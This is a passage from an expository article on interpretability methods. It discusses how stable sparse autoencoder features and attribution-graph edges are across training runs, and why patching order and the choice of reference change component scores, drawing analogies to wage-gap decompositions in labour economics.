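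To check whether the features of a large dictionary can be broken down, they then trained a second autoencoder on its 49,152 decoder directions. This autoencoder approximated each direction as a combination of about four simpler ones. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein became a combination that included directions for scientists, famous people and Germany. The combinations explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so much of what distinguishes the original features was lost.

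The sparsity penalty can lead autoencoders to learn such combinations. Suppose the inputs are shapes in three colours and three forms. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each form, represents a blue square with two active features. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. The penalty therefore favours the nine combinations if the dictionary has room for them. A graph built from the first dictionary has a "blue" node and a "square" node, each with its own edges, while a graph built from the second has a single "blue square" node.

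Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that models have a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, features from small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes.

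Their theory also predicts that a broad feature can disappear when it splits into specific ones and return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both. Peng and colleagues found cases of this. Their results suggest that the most common features are fairly robust. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2% of the largest dictionary, so most of its features could still vary from run to run. It is also unclear how well results from embedding models apply to the internal activations used for circuits.

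### Translating one graph into another

If two dictionaries contain different features, comparing their graphs node by node may be the wrong test. Li instead asked whether one can calculate the first graph from the second. Take a dictionary at one layer and another at the next layer. Let the columns of $D$ be the decoder directions of the upstream features, and the rows of $E$ the encoder directions of the downstream features. Let $J$ be the derivative of the transformer block between them, at one token position. The graph is then

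$$W = EJD.$$

The entry in row $j$ and column $i$ estimates how much the score of downstream feature $j$ changes for each unit of upstream feature $i$. (The score is the encoder's output before the autoencoder decides which features are active.)

Now suppose that training run A and training run B give different dictionaries at both layers. If each of A's decoder directions is a combination of B's, we can write $D_A = D_B M$. If each of A's encoder directions is a combination of B's, we can write $E_A = N E_B$. Substituting both into the formula for A's graph leaves B's graph in the middle. This is Li's transfer theorem:

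$$W_A = N W_B M.$$

This resembles the rule for edge matrices under a change of basis, but $M$ and $N$ don't have to be invertible or even square, so the two dictionaries can have different sizes.

For example, suppose A's "blue square" direction is the sum of B's "blue" and "square" directions, and the two runs share a target feature. If B's edges to the target have weights of 2 from "blue" and −0.5 from "square", A's edge from "blue square" has a weight of 1.5. The graphs describe the same connection, although no single edge in B's graph corresponds to A's edge.

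The theorem alone is a weak guarantee, because an overcomplete dictionary normally spans the whole activation space, so some exact $M$ and $N$ almost always exist. Each feature of A might then be a combination of hundreds of B's features, and the translation is informative only if combinations of a few features are enough. Li therefore limited each combination to at most 32 of B's directions, with no negative weights.

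Li tested this with six training runs on Pythia-70M, each giving a pair of dictionaries with 16,384 features, of which up to 32 were active at a time. The score for a translation is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the sum of the squared edge weights. A perfect translation scores 1, and predicting no edges scores 0. For the whole graph, sparse combinations scored 0.57, while matching features one to one scored 0.22. Random combinations of the same length scored almost zero.

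The score of 0.57 depends on how many directions each combination can use. In a preliminary sample, the score rose from about 0.25 with one direction to 0.57 with 32 and was still rising. Only 20% of A's upstream decoder directions were close to a single direction in B. Of the downstream encoder directions, 12% were close to a single direction, and 76% had no close approximation even with 32. The encoder side of the graph therefore seems harder to reproduce.

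Analysts usually look only at edges between active features. When Li predicted the edges between A's active features from all of B's features, the score was 0.85. It fell to 0.47 when B's graph contained only its own active features, as an analyst would normally see it. One-to-one matching scored 0.36 in that case, so sparse combinations had a much smaller advantage.

In the "blue square" example, this loss occurs if B's autoencoder leaves "square" inactive on the input. The −0.5 edge from "square" is then missing from the graph, so the translation gives A's edge a weight of 2 instead of 1.5.

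Most of the loss came from features that had narrowly missed being active. Adding back the tenth of B's inactive features with the highest scores recovered 73% of the loss, while adding a random tenth recovered 11%. But a tenth is about 1,600 features at each layer, compared with 32 active ones, so a graph that included them would be far too large to read.

### Small changes near the selection cutoff

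In a TopK autoencoder, the $k$th largest score is the cutoff for being active. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move before the feature becomes active or inactive. If the margin is small, a tiny change in the activation can replace one active feature with another.

Suppose an autoencoder keeps the two largest scores, and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9, so their coefficients are 5, 3 and 0. An intervention at the previous layer changes the scores to 5, 2.8 and 2.95, so the coefficients become 5, 0 and 2.95. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection and predicts 5, 2.8 and 0. Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the two largest again, which gives the correct coefficients here.

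In five public pairs of TopK dictionaries for Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. On the main pair, the median prediction error was 0.739 for the ordinary graph and 0.121 for the margin graph, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

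The ordinary graph's error was only 0.075 for a pair of ReLU autoencoders, whose coefficients fall to zero gradually, so the problem seems to come mainly from the TopK rule. The margin graph did slightly worse than the ordinary graph on the main pair when Li removed all 16 active features at once. Rerunning the block gives exact coefficients, and for 48 interventions on a graphics processor it took less than a third as long as the margin graph.

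The margin graph's better coefficients gave worse predictions of the model's output than the ordinary graph's. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement, using sentences with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. After each intervention on a feature, Li inserted the predicted coefficients at the next layer and measured how far the model's preference for the correct verb was from its true value. The average error was 0.285 logits with the margin graph, 0.146 with the ordinary graph, and 0.237 when predicting no change.

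The exact coefficients also gave a large error (0.269), so inaccurate coefficients can't explain the result. When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's reconstruction jumps, even if the activation has barely moved. In the three-feature example, no score changes by more than 0.2, but two coefficients change by about 3. In the real model, the autoencoder's reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels most of the jump. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so the full jump remained.

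The test covered one pair of dictionaries and one task, but it still gives good reason to be cautious about which features a graph shows as active, because the cutoff can make a feature appear or disappear while the model's computation stays nearly the same. The reconstruction error also matters for longer paths. When Li predicted effects two layers later using only the decoded features in between, the ordinary graph's error was 0.884. Passing on the predicted change in the activation itself reduced the error to 0.053.

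### Claims about one edge and claims about a group

An edge between two named features, such as the one from "accountant" to "an" in Qwen-3, can recur in a second dictionary only if both features do. If 42% of features recur, and the two ends of an edge recur independently, about 18% of edges have both ends in the second dictionary. If 75% recur, the figure is 56%. Published edges may recur more often, since the features that matter most to the model tend to be more stable. Transcoder features that resemble single neurons are also more stable.

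A researcher who wants to make a claim about one edge should therefore train at least one more dictionary from a different starting point. Both of the edge's features should have matches in the new dictionary, in encoder direction as well as decoder direction, and the edge between those matches should have a similar weight. Good matches seem to behave alike. When a feature in Li's dictionaries had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the match was active at the same position 84% of the time, compared with 8% when Li shuffled the positions.

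If the edge doesn't recur, the effect of setting the "accountant" feature to zero is still a fact about the model. But as with the "Aunt Sally" test, that effect doesn't show that the feature and the edge are separate parts of the computation.

Another option is to build the dictionary from features that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. A graph built from it should depend less on the seed, though they didn't test this.

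Claims about groups of features are more likely to hold across dictionaries, because a feature in one dictionary can correspond to several in another. The rise from 0.22 to 0.57 in Li's whole-graph scores supports this. However, adding up the edges of a group's active features isn't enough, since some of the same effect may come from features just below the cutoff in another run. It would be safer to define the group by the subspace its directions span and measure what happens when the activation's component in that subspace changes, because this doesn't depend on which features are active.

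There is little direct evidence on whether a small group of features chosen for its meaning, such as the "Texas" features in the Dallas example, would recur in a second run. This is because Li's scores cover thousands of features at once, and the recurring subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found come from about 1,600 unstable features in each run. Researchers could check this by using Li's maps $M$ and $N$ to find the corresponding features in a second run, then comparing the total effect of the two groups.

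## Why does the order in which parts are removed change their scores?

Even after the parts of a circuit have been chosen, their scores can depend on the order in which they are removed. Removing an attention head from an intact model can have a very different effect from removing it after several others. Labour economists have a similar problem when they divide a change in wages among its causes.

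### Dividing up a change in wages

Suppose that wage inequality rose between 1980 and 2000, while union membership fell and manufacturing shrank. To find out how much of the rise came from the decline of unions, an economist has to estimate what inequality would have been if only union membership had changed. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) describes a way to do this by reweighting the workers from the first year. If union membership among workers with similar jobs and education fell from 30% in 1980 to 15% in 2000, each union member in that group counts half as much in the 1980 data (0.15/0.30) and each non-member about 1.21 times as much (0.85/0.70). The estimate is the inequality among the reweighted workers.

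Fortin and colleagues call a decomposition detailed when it assigns a component of the total to each explanatory variable. When the make-up of the workforce changes, a variable's component is the part of the resulting effect due only to the change in that variable's own distribution.

With two variables, the economist could change union membership to its 2000 level, record the effect, change it back, and then do the same for industry. The components usually don't add up to the whole effect, except in linear models. If she instead leaves each change in place while making the next, the components add up, because the last step produces the full 2000 workforce, but they depend on which change came first. If unions have an especially large effect in manufacturing, their decline has a larger effect with the industries of 1980 than with those of 2000. Fortin and colleagues call a procedure path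 independent if the order of the steps doesn't affect the results.

### The interaction term

A product is the simplest case of path dependence. Let $f = xy$ be someone's pay, where $x$ is the number of hours worked and $y$ is the hourly wage. Hours rise from 1 to 3 and the wage rises from 1 to 2, so pay rises from 1 to 6. If hours change first, they add 2, because the old wage still applies, and the wage then adds 3. If the wage changes first, it adds 1, and hours then add 4.

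| Procedure | Hours | Wage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change hours, then the wage | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Change the wage, then hours | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Change each alone, starting from (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Undo each alone, starting from (3, 2) | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The numbers differ because the worker earns the extra wage of 1 on two extra hours, and this part of the pay rise needs both changes. It is called the interaction term:

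$$f(3,2) - f(3,1) - f(1,2) + f(1,1) = 6 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 2.$$

Whichever of hours and the wage changes second receives all of the extra effect of changing both. Averaging over both orders would split this effect evenly, but Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends reporting it separately, which here gives 2 for hours, 1 for the wage and 2 for the combination. Her example is a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so there is no good reason to assign the pleasure of drinking it to either one.

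The choice of which factor's effect includes the interaction term can reverse a conclusion. Naszodi studied census data on how often people live with a partner who has the same level of education. In Romania between 1977 and 1992, the effect of changing preferences on this share was negative on its own, but positive with the interaction term added. The American or Portuguese data alone would have given her little reason to worry about this choice.

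Separate interaction terms are easy to read with two factors, but $n$ factors have $2^n - n - 1$ of them, or 1,013 for ten factors. *Decomposing the Composition Effect* (2012) divides them into two-way and higher-order interactions, and adds a term for changes in how the variables depend on one another. Fortin and colleagues describe the simpler option of measuring each factor's effect as if it were the last to change. The results don't depend on an order, but they don't sum to the total change, and the remainder is hard to interpret.

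Analysts sometimes have a good reason to prefer one order. For example, Fortin and colleagues mention research on young people that controls for gender and race before test scores and schooling, which come later in life. The layers of a neural network also run in a fixed order. But heads in the same layer run in parallel, and it isn't obvious that analysts should remove a part first just because it runs first.

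### Removing a part and restoring it

Researchers call the kind of activation patching described so far "noising". In "denoising", they run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore one part to its clean value.

Noising scores a part as if it were removed first, and denoising as if it were removed last. In noising, the part's activation changes to its corrupted value while the rest of the model still runs on the clean prompt. In denoising, the rest of the model already runs on the corrupted prompt, and the score is the difference that the part still makes. If the output is $xy$, with clean values (3, 2) and corrupted values (1, 1), noising gives $x$ a score of 6 − 2 = 4 and denoising gives it 3 − 1 = 2.

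Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the noising score always equals the denoising score plus the interaction term. Let $Y(p, q)$ be the metric when the rest of the model runs on prompt $p$ and the part has its value from prompt $q$, with $c$ for clean and $d$ for corrupted. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(c,c) - Y(c,d)}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y(d,c) - Y(d,d)}_{\text{denoising}} + \text{INT},$$

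$$\text{INT} = Y(c,c) - Y(d,c) - Y(c,d) + Y(d,d).$$

For a smooth metric, they also showed that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the part's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the part through the residual stream, and $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, averaged over the states between the four runs. In the product example the changes are 2 and 1 and the mixed second derivative is 1, which gives 2 again. Like the patching score of a whole head, the interaction is the same in every basis, so better coordinates can't remove it.

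The interaction is zero if everything after the part is linear, so the order doesn't matter for the edges into a feature's pre-activation in an attribution graph. However, freezing the attention patterns hides some interactions.

How much the order matters varies a lot. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues compared the noising and denoising rankings of all attention heads. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the task of naming the recipient in a sentence about two people, it was 0.509 with a corrupted prompt in which no name appears twice. It was only 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about picking a later year. A published list of important heads could therefore have been quite different if the researchers had patched in the other direction.

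In some common tests of circuit-finding methods, researchers compile a short program into the weights of a small transformer so that they know the true circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every part and every input, so a method can do well on these models without handling interactions.

With more than two factors, an analyst can also remove a factor at a step between the first and the last. In a circuit of 26 heads, an analyst can remove a given head after any subset of the other 25, so that head can have about 33.6 million different scores.

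### AND gates and OR gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe interactions with three kinds of gate. An AND gate is active only if both of its inputs are, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER sums them. Let each input be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Either input then gets these scores:

| Gate | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
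|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising the inputs of an OR gate one at a time misses both, because either one is enough to keep the output on. Denoising has the same problem with an AND gate, where restoring one input has no effect without the other. Noising the inputs of an AND gate one at a time also overstates their total effect, since each scores 1 but removing both lowers the output by only 1.

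Most methods for finding circuits use noising, but they fail on OR gates in different ways. Attribution patching finds neither input, because the gradient is zero where a change in one input makes no difference. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal hurts performance. It drops whichever input of an OR gate it tests first, because the second still works, and then keeps the second. The order of the search therefore determines which input appears in the published circuit.

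The usual tests don't catch this error equally well. A circuit can have perfect faithfulness with only one input of each OR gate, because one is enough to produce the behaviour. But if we remove that circuit from the model, the other input still produces the behaviour, so the completeness score is too high. The reverse holds for AND gates, where faithfulness requires both inputs but removing either one stops the behaviour.

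Chen and colleagues therefore find one circuit with noising and another with denoising. They label connections that appear only in the noising circuit as AND, those that appear only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER. The labels are reliable only if the two circuits use comparable cutoffs, because a stricter cutoff for one circuit makes some ADDER connections look like AND or OR. Real heads also do things the gates don't describe, such as pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

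### Backup heads in GPT-2

The recipient-naming circuit in GPT-2 small contains something like an OR gate. In the earlier example, where John hands something to Mary, three heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped this circuit in 2023, also found eight backup heads that matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing the three name movers changes the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Researchers call this compensation by the backups self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

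A backup head that does nothing in the intact model can look exactly like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues proved that scoring parts one at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish the two. They instead measured the effect of removing each head, first with the name movers present and then without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This growth comes from interactions of every order between the head and the name movers.

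In this ranking, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so damage in general doesn't explain the result. The main limitation is that the analyst must already know which heads are primary.

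Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that both noising and denoising misrank heads in this circuit. One name mover had the highest denoising score of all 144 heads, 2.575, but ranked twelfth under noising, with a score of 0.294. Denoising underrated nine heads that help detect which name appears twice. It placed only one of them among the top 26 heads, while noising placed all nine there. These heads pass information to later heads, so restoring one of them does little when the rest of the chain still runs on the corrupted prompt.

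The eight backups also responded differently when the researchers removed the name movers. One backup's noising score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as a backup's should. Another went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Three of the eight had about the same effect with or without the name movers.

The order matters even if we treat the circuit's 26 heads as one part and the other 118 as another. Removing only the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, removing only the other heads lowers it by 1.44, and removing all 144 lowers it by 3.68. The circuit therefore scores 4.75 if we remove it first and about 2.2 if we remove it last, while the other heads score 1.44 if we remove them first and about −1.1 if we remove them last.

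Faithfulness and completeness have the same problem, because each measures one of these orders. With the definitions given earlier, this circuit has a faithfulness of about 0.61 and a completeness of about −0.29. The negative completeness means that the model does worse without the circuit than with no heads working normally. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argue that analysts should report interactions like this one instead of trying to eliminate them, since they show which heads depend on which. That seems right for a small number of groups, but single heads have far too many interactions to report them all.

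### Holding the backups still

Philosophers who study causation have a standard example of a backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that the throw made no difference. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then breaks only if Suzy throws.

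*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) applies this idea to circuits. The method overwrites a set of parts $M$ with values from the corrupted prompt while pinning some later parts $W$, called witnesses, to their values on the clean prompt. A pinned backup can't respond to the loss of a name mover. In GPT-2 small, using witnesses instead of ordinary noising raised the name movers' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60.

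Both pairs of numbers are correct. The 0.14 is how much performance the model loses without its name movers, and the 1.16 estimates how much they contribute when some of the compensation can't happen. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour needs a number like 0.14, because the model will compensate. A number like 1.16 is more useful for explaining what the intact model does, although it comes from combinations of activations that the model might never produce by itself.

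Analysts rarely know in advance which parts to pin. The witness-integrated set effect therefore averages over random sets of parts and witnesses:

$$\text{WISE} = \mathbb{E}_{M,W}\Big[Y\big(c;\, M_c, W_c\big) - Y\big(c;\, M_d, W_c\big)\Big].$$

Here $Y$ is the metric on the clean prompt $c$, and the subscripts show which prompt supplies the values of $M$ and $W$. This is the noising version, and denoising has a corresponding one. If a primary head and its backup are in the same random set, removing both reveals their joint effect. If only the primary head is in the set, pinning the backup has a similar result.

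To score a part, researchers can compare random sets that contain it with sets of the same size that don't. These scores are useful for ranking parts, but they don't measure how much each part contributes. Suppose there are three parts and only one has any effect, worth 1. A useless part then scores −0.5, because sets that leave it out are more likely to include the useful one.

### Learning which sets matter

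Sampling enough sets is slow for large models, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues also built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets to try. Each head has a trainable number that controls how often it enters a set. At each step, the method draws several sets, overwrites them, and adjusts the numbers to favour the sets whose removal lowers task performance most. The sets shrink during training, for example from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small. Large sets can reveal effects that depend on several heads, and small ones help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them.

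They tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One measure was the effect of removing a circuit as a fraction of the effect of removing all heads, averaged over circuit sizes with extra weight on small circuits. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 on this measure, and ordinary noising of one head at a time scored 0.64. Both scored 0.59 on faithfulness. Choosing the best configuration for each task raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.67 and 0.61. The clearest practical gain was speed on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, where training took 14 to 16 minutes and noising each head took 97 minutes.

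Training on sets of decreasing size did better than training on single heads in all three models, which is good evidence that joint effects matter. The evidence for witnesses is weaker. Pinning all available witnesses lowered every score in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it made the circuits more specific to their task, but reduced both faithfulness and the effect of removal. None of the three standard configurations pinned any witnesses. Witnesses correct the ranking of the name movers, but they haven't yet improved circuit discovery in general.

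Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, take another approach and train a single order of parts, from most to least important. At each training step, the method picks a random number $k$ and gives part $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(S_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k,$$

where $S_i$ is the part's score and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights sum to $k$. With scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and $k = 2$, the constant is 0 and the weights are about 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. The first part then keeps 88% of its own value and takes the other 12% from the corrupted prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour for all values of $k$ on average. A part's weight never falls as $k$ grows, so the resulting circuits fit inside one another like Russian dolls.

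After one step of plain gradient descent, the method's scores match those of integrated gradients on average, apart from a constant shift and a weighting of the path. Further training lets the method account for interactions between parts. It doesn't divide an interaction fairly among them, because it is trained only to find an order in which the early parts preserve the behaviour well. For an OR gate, this training does little to raise the second input's rank once the first is in the circuit.

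Matryoshka attribution leads the public Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures the area under the faithfulness curve as circuits grow, so a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that many circuits produce a much larger logit difference than the full model, which can happen if they leave out heads that favour the wrong answer. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and note that the measure gives most of its weight to large circuits. They added a measure that rewards small circuits for preserving the model's choice of answer. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution beat integrated gradients or came close, depending on whether the parts were whole components, neurons or autoencoder features.

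Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark, and each method did better at what it had trained for. Matryoshka attribution, which keeps a set of parts and corrupts the rest, reached high faithfulness with smaller circuits. JuntaLearner, which corrupts the set itself, found heads whose removal hurt task performance more. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12, and Matryoshka attribution 1.0, on a measure that penalises circuits for overshooting the model as well as for falling short.

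## Why does the choice of reference change the scores?

A part's score depends on the reference even when there is only one part to remove, and so no order to choose. A different reference can change the size of the score or even its sign. Labour economists face the same problem when they explain a pay gap between two groups, and have argued about it since the 1970s.

### Whose pay rates should value the differences?

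The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973, divides a gap in average pay between two groups into two parts. The explained part comes from differences in the groups' characteristics, such as education. The unexplained part comes from differences in what the groups earn with the same characteristics, and researchers sometimes interpret it as discrimination.

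The method fits one linear regression per group. For group $g$, let $\alpha_g$ be the constant, $\beta_g$ the coefficients and $\bar X_g$ the average characteristics. With group A's coefficients as the reference, the gap is

$$\bar Y_A - \bar Y_B = \underbrace{(\bar X_A - \bar X_B)^{\top}\beta_A}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + \bar X_B^{\top}(\beta_A - \beta_B)}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

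With group B's coefficients, $\beta_B$ replaces $\beta_A$ in the explained part, and $\bar X_A$ replaces $\bar X_B$ in the unexplained part.

Suppose members of group A earn 14 with a degree and 10 without, while members of group B earn 11 and 8. Three quarters of A and half of B have degrees, so the averages are 13 and 9.5 and the gap is 3.5. A degree adds 4 to pay in group A. At that rate, A's extra degrees explain 0.25 × 4 = 1 of the gap and leave 2.5 unexplained. A degree adds only 3 in group B, and at that rate A's extra degrees explain 0.75 and leave 2.75.

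Economists call this the index number problem. The two answers differ by 0.25, which is the interaction between having more degrees and earning more for each one. Choosing a reference group means choosing whether characteristics or pay rates change first, so the index number problem is a case of path dependence.

The choice of reference can change whether the unexplained part of a gap is statistically significant. In American survey data from 2000, Fortin and colleagues decomposed a gap of 0.233 in average log wages between men and women. With men's coefficients as the reference, the unexplained part was only 0.036, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With women's coefficients, or a weighted average of the two, it was larger and statistically significant. Men's coefficients aren't an obvious default, since men's current pay may not be what women would earn without discrimination.

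Switching the reference group can change the sign of the explained part. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared death rates among men and women in intensive care. They formed 139 overlapping subsets from the records of 3,429 patients and decomposed the gap in each subset twice, using each group as the reference. The explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a transformer trained to make predictions from tables of data.

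Many of these reversals could be noise. A hundred of the subsets were random samples of patients, and only 2 of the 27 reversals and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level. A reversal could meet that standard even if only one of the two conflicting estimates differed clearly from zero.

In one of the significant cases, patients whose heart rate on admission was between the median and the 75th percentile, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women's coefficients, the explained part was 2.1 points, which suggests that men's condition on admission accounted for more than half of the gap. With men's coefficients, it was −0.7 points, which suggests that their condition should have slightly lowered their death rate. The negative estimate wasn't significant, so there is little evidence that the men arrived healthier than the women. But a researcher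 who used only women's coefficients would have been too confident that the men arrived sicker.

The reversal happened because several measurements predicted higher mortality in women and lower mortality in men. If coefficients were spread evenly over a range centred on zero, switching the reference would change the sign of the explained part half the time. In the linear regressions, the sign changed in only 11 of the 139 subsets, probably because most risk factors work in the same direction for both sexes. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the results for both references. Averaging them would hide the difference. In the heart-rate example the average is 0.007, which looks like a small effect found with both references.

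### The category that the regression leaves out

A second choice of reference affects how the unexplained part divides among the characteristics. It is the closest economic counterpart of basis dependence.

A regression with a constant can't include a separate variable for every category, because the variables would be redundant, so the analyst omits one. The constant is then the pay of people in the omitted category. In the example, if the variable equals 1 for people with a degree, the constants are 10 for group A and 8 for group B, and their difference contributes 2 to the unexplained gap. A degree adds 4 in group A and 3 in group B, and half of group B has one, so the degree contributes 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5, for a total unexplained gap of 2.5.

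If the variable instead equals 1 for people *without* a degree, the constants become 14 and 11, which differ by 3. Lacking a degree changes pay by −4 in A and −3 in B, so this variable's share is 0.5 × (−4 + 3) = −0.5. The wages and the total of 2.5 are unchanged, but education now seems to narrow the unexplained gap instead of widening it.

Recoding the variable is a change of coordinates. It turns the pair $(1, D)$, where $D$ is the degree variable, into $(1, 1-D)$, and an invertible matrix does this:

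$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The differences between the groups' coefficients transform by the inverse transpose, as gradients do when activations change basis, so again only the total stays the same.

Oaxaca and Ransom (1999), in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, showed that the choice of reference category affects a set of categories' share of the unexplained part but not its share of the explained part. The explained part multiplies coefficients by differences in characteristics. The constant is the same for everyone, so it drops out of those differences, and moving pay into or out of it doesn't change the explained part.

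This protection applies only to the set as a whole. In Fortin and colleagues' wage data, men's and women's different industries explained 0.017 of the gap whichever industry the regression omitted. But changing the omitted industry changed the coefficient that determined manufacturing's part of this from 0.034 to 0.093, and changed industry's contribution to the unexplained part from −0.092 to 0.014. Fortin and colleagues write in a footnote that variables with only two categories don't have this problem, but the degree example shows that they do.

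### Can averaging remove the arbitrary choice?

Yun (2003), in *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, proposed averaging the results over every possible omitted category. This doesn't require running a regression for each one. If $\beta_k$ is the coefficient of category $k$, with zero for the omitted category, and $\bar\beta$ is the plain average of these coefficients, the normalised regression uses

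$$\tilde\beta_k = \beta_k - \bar\beta, \qquad \tilde\alpha = \alpha + \bar\beta.$$

The result is the same whichever category the original regression omitted. In the degree example, the constants become 12 and 9.5, which differ by 2.5, and education's share is zero.

Yun's rule gives every category equal weight, but an analyst could instead weight categories by how common they are. Yun objects that this forces the categories' total contribution to average pay to be zero. The problem with equal weights is that they depend on how finely the analyst divides the categories. Suppose we split people without degrees into those who finished school and those who didn't, and both groups earn the same. Pay without a degree then gets two thirds of the weight, and education's share rises from 0 to 0.17.

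| What the constant represents | Constant's share | Education's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without a degree | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pay with a degree | 3 | −0.5 |
| Equal-weight average of the two | 2.5 | 0 |
| Average weighted by numbers of people, for groups of equal size | 2.625 | −0.125 |
| Equal-weight average after splitting "no degree" in two | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Fortin and colleagues conclude that a result nobody can interpret isn't worth having, even if it doesn't depend on the omitted category. They prefer a familiar reference, such as high-school graduates, that lets readers compare studies. This seems right, since averaging makes the answer reproducible but the analyst still has to choose the weights and the categories.

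Continuous variables, such as the activations in a neural network, are harder still. Measuring age from 18 instead of from birth changes age's share of the unexplained part. As Yun points out, there are infinitely many possible starting points, so we can't average over them all and have to rely on convention.

### Where zero lies in a network

Some attribution methods score a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the output rises by 3 for each unit increase in that activation. Its score is 6. If we add 10 to the stored activation and subtract 30 from the next layer's bias to compensate, the network computes the same output and the gradient is still 3, but the stored activation is now 12 and the score is 36.

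Multiplying an activation *difference* by the gradient avoids this. If the reference activation is 1, the score is 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 before the shift and 3 × (12 − 11) = 3 after it. For any shift $c$, activation $x$, reference $x'$ and gradient $g$,

$$\big((x + c) - (x' + c)\big)^{\top} g = (x - x')^{\top} g, \qquad \text{but} \qquad (x+c)^{\top}g = x^{\top}g + c^{\top}g.$$

Shifting the zero point is another way to change a score, since the changes of basis described earlier all left zero where it was. Some researchers make insensitivity to such shifts an axiom. The difference-based score is insensitive to them because the added constant cancels, as it does in the explained part of a wage gap. The score based on the activation itself depends on where zero is, like the unexplained part of the gap.

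Zero also means different things in different dictionaries. Setting all of an MLP's neurons to zero removes its output, except for any bias. Setting all of a sparse autoencoder's features to zero leaves the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which is learned from the data. Comparing neurons with features under zero ablation may therefore involve two different references.

Edge weights in attribution graphs multiply a feature's activation by a fixed weight, so their reference is an activation of zero. This is a natural choice for a feature that is usually off. But a feature that is equally active on every prompt can have a large edge weight even though it doesn't help distinguish one prompt from another. If we measured its activation relative to its average, the edge weight would be zero, and the constant term would absorb its contribution, just as it absorbs the omitted category's average pay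 in a wage regression.

### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

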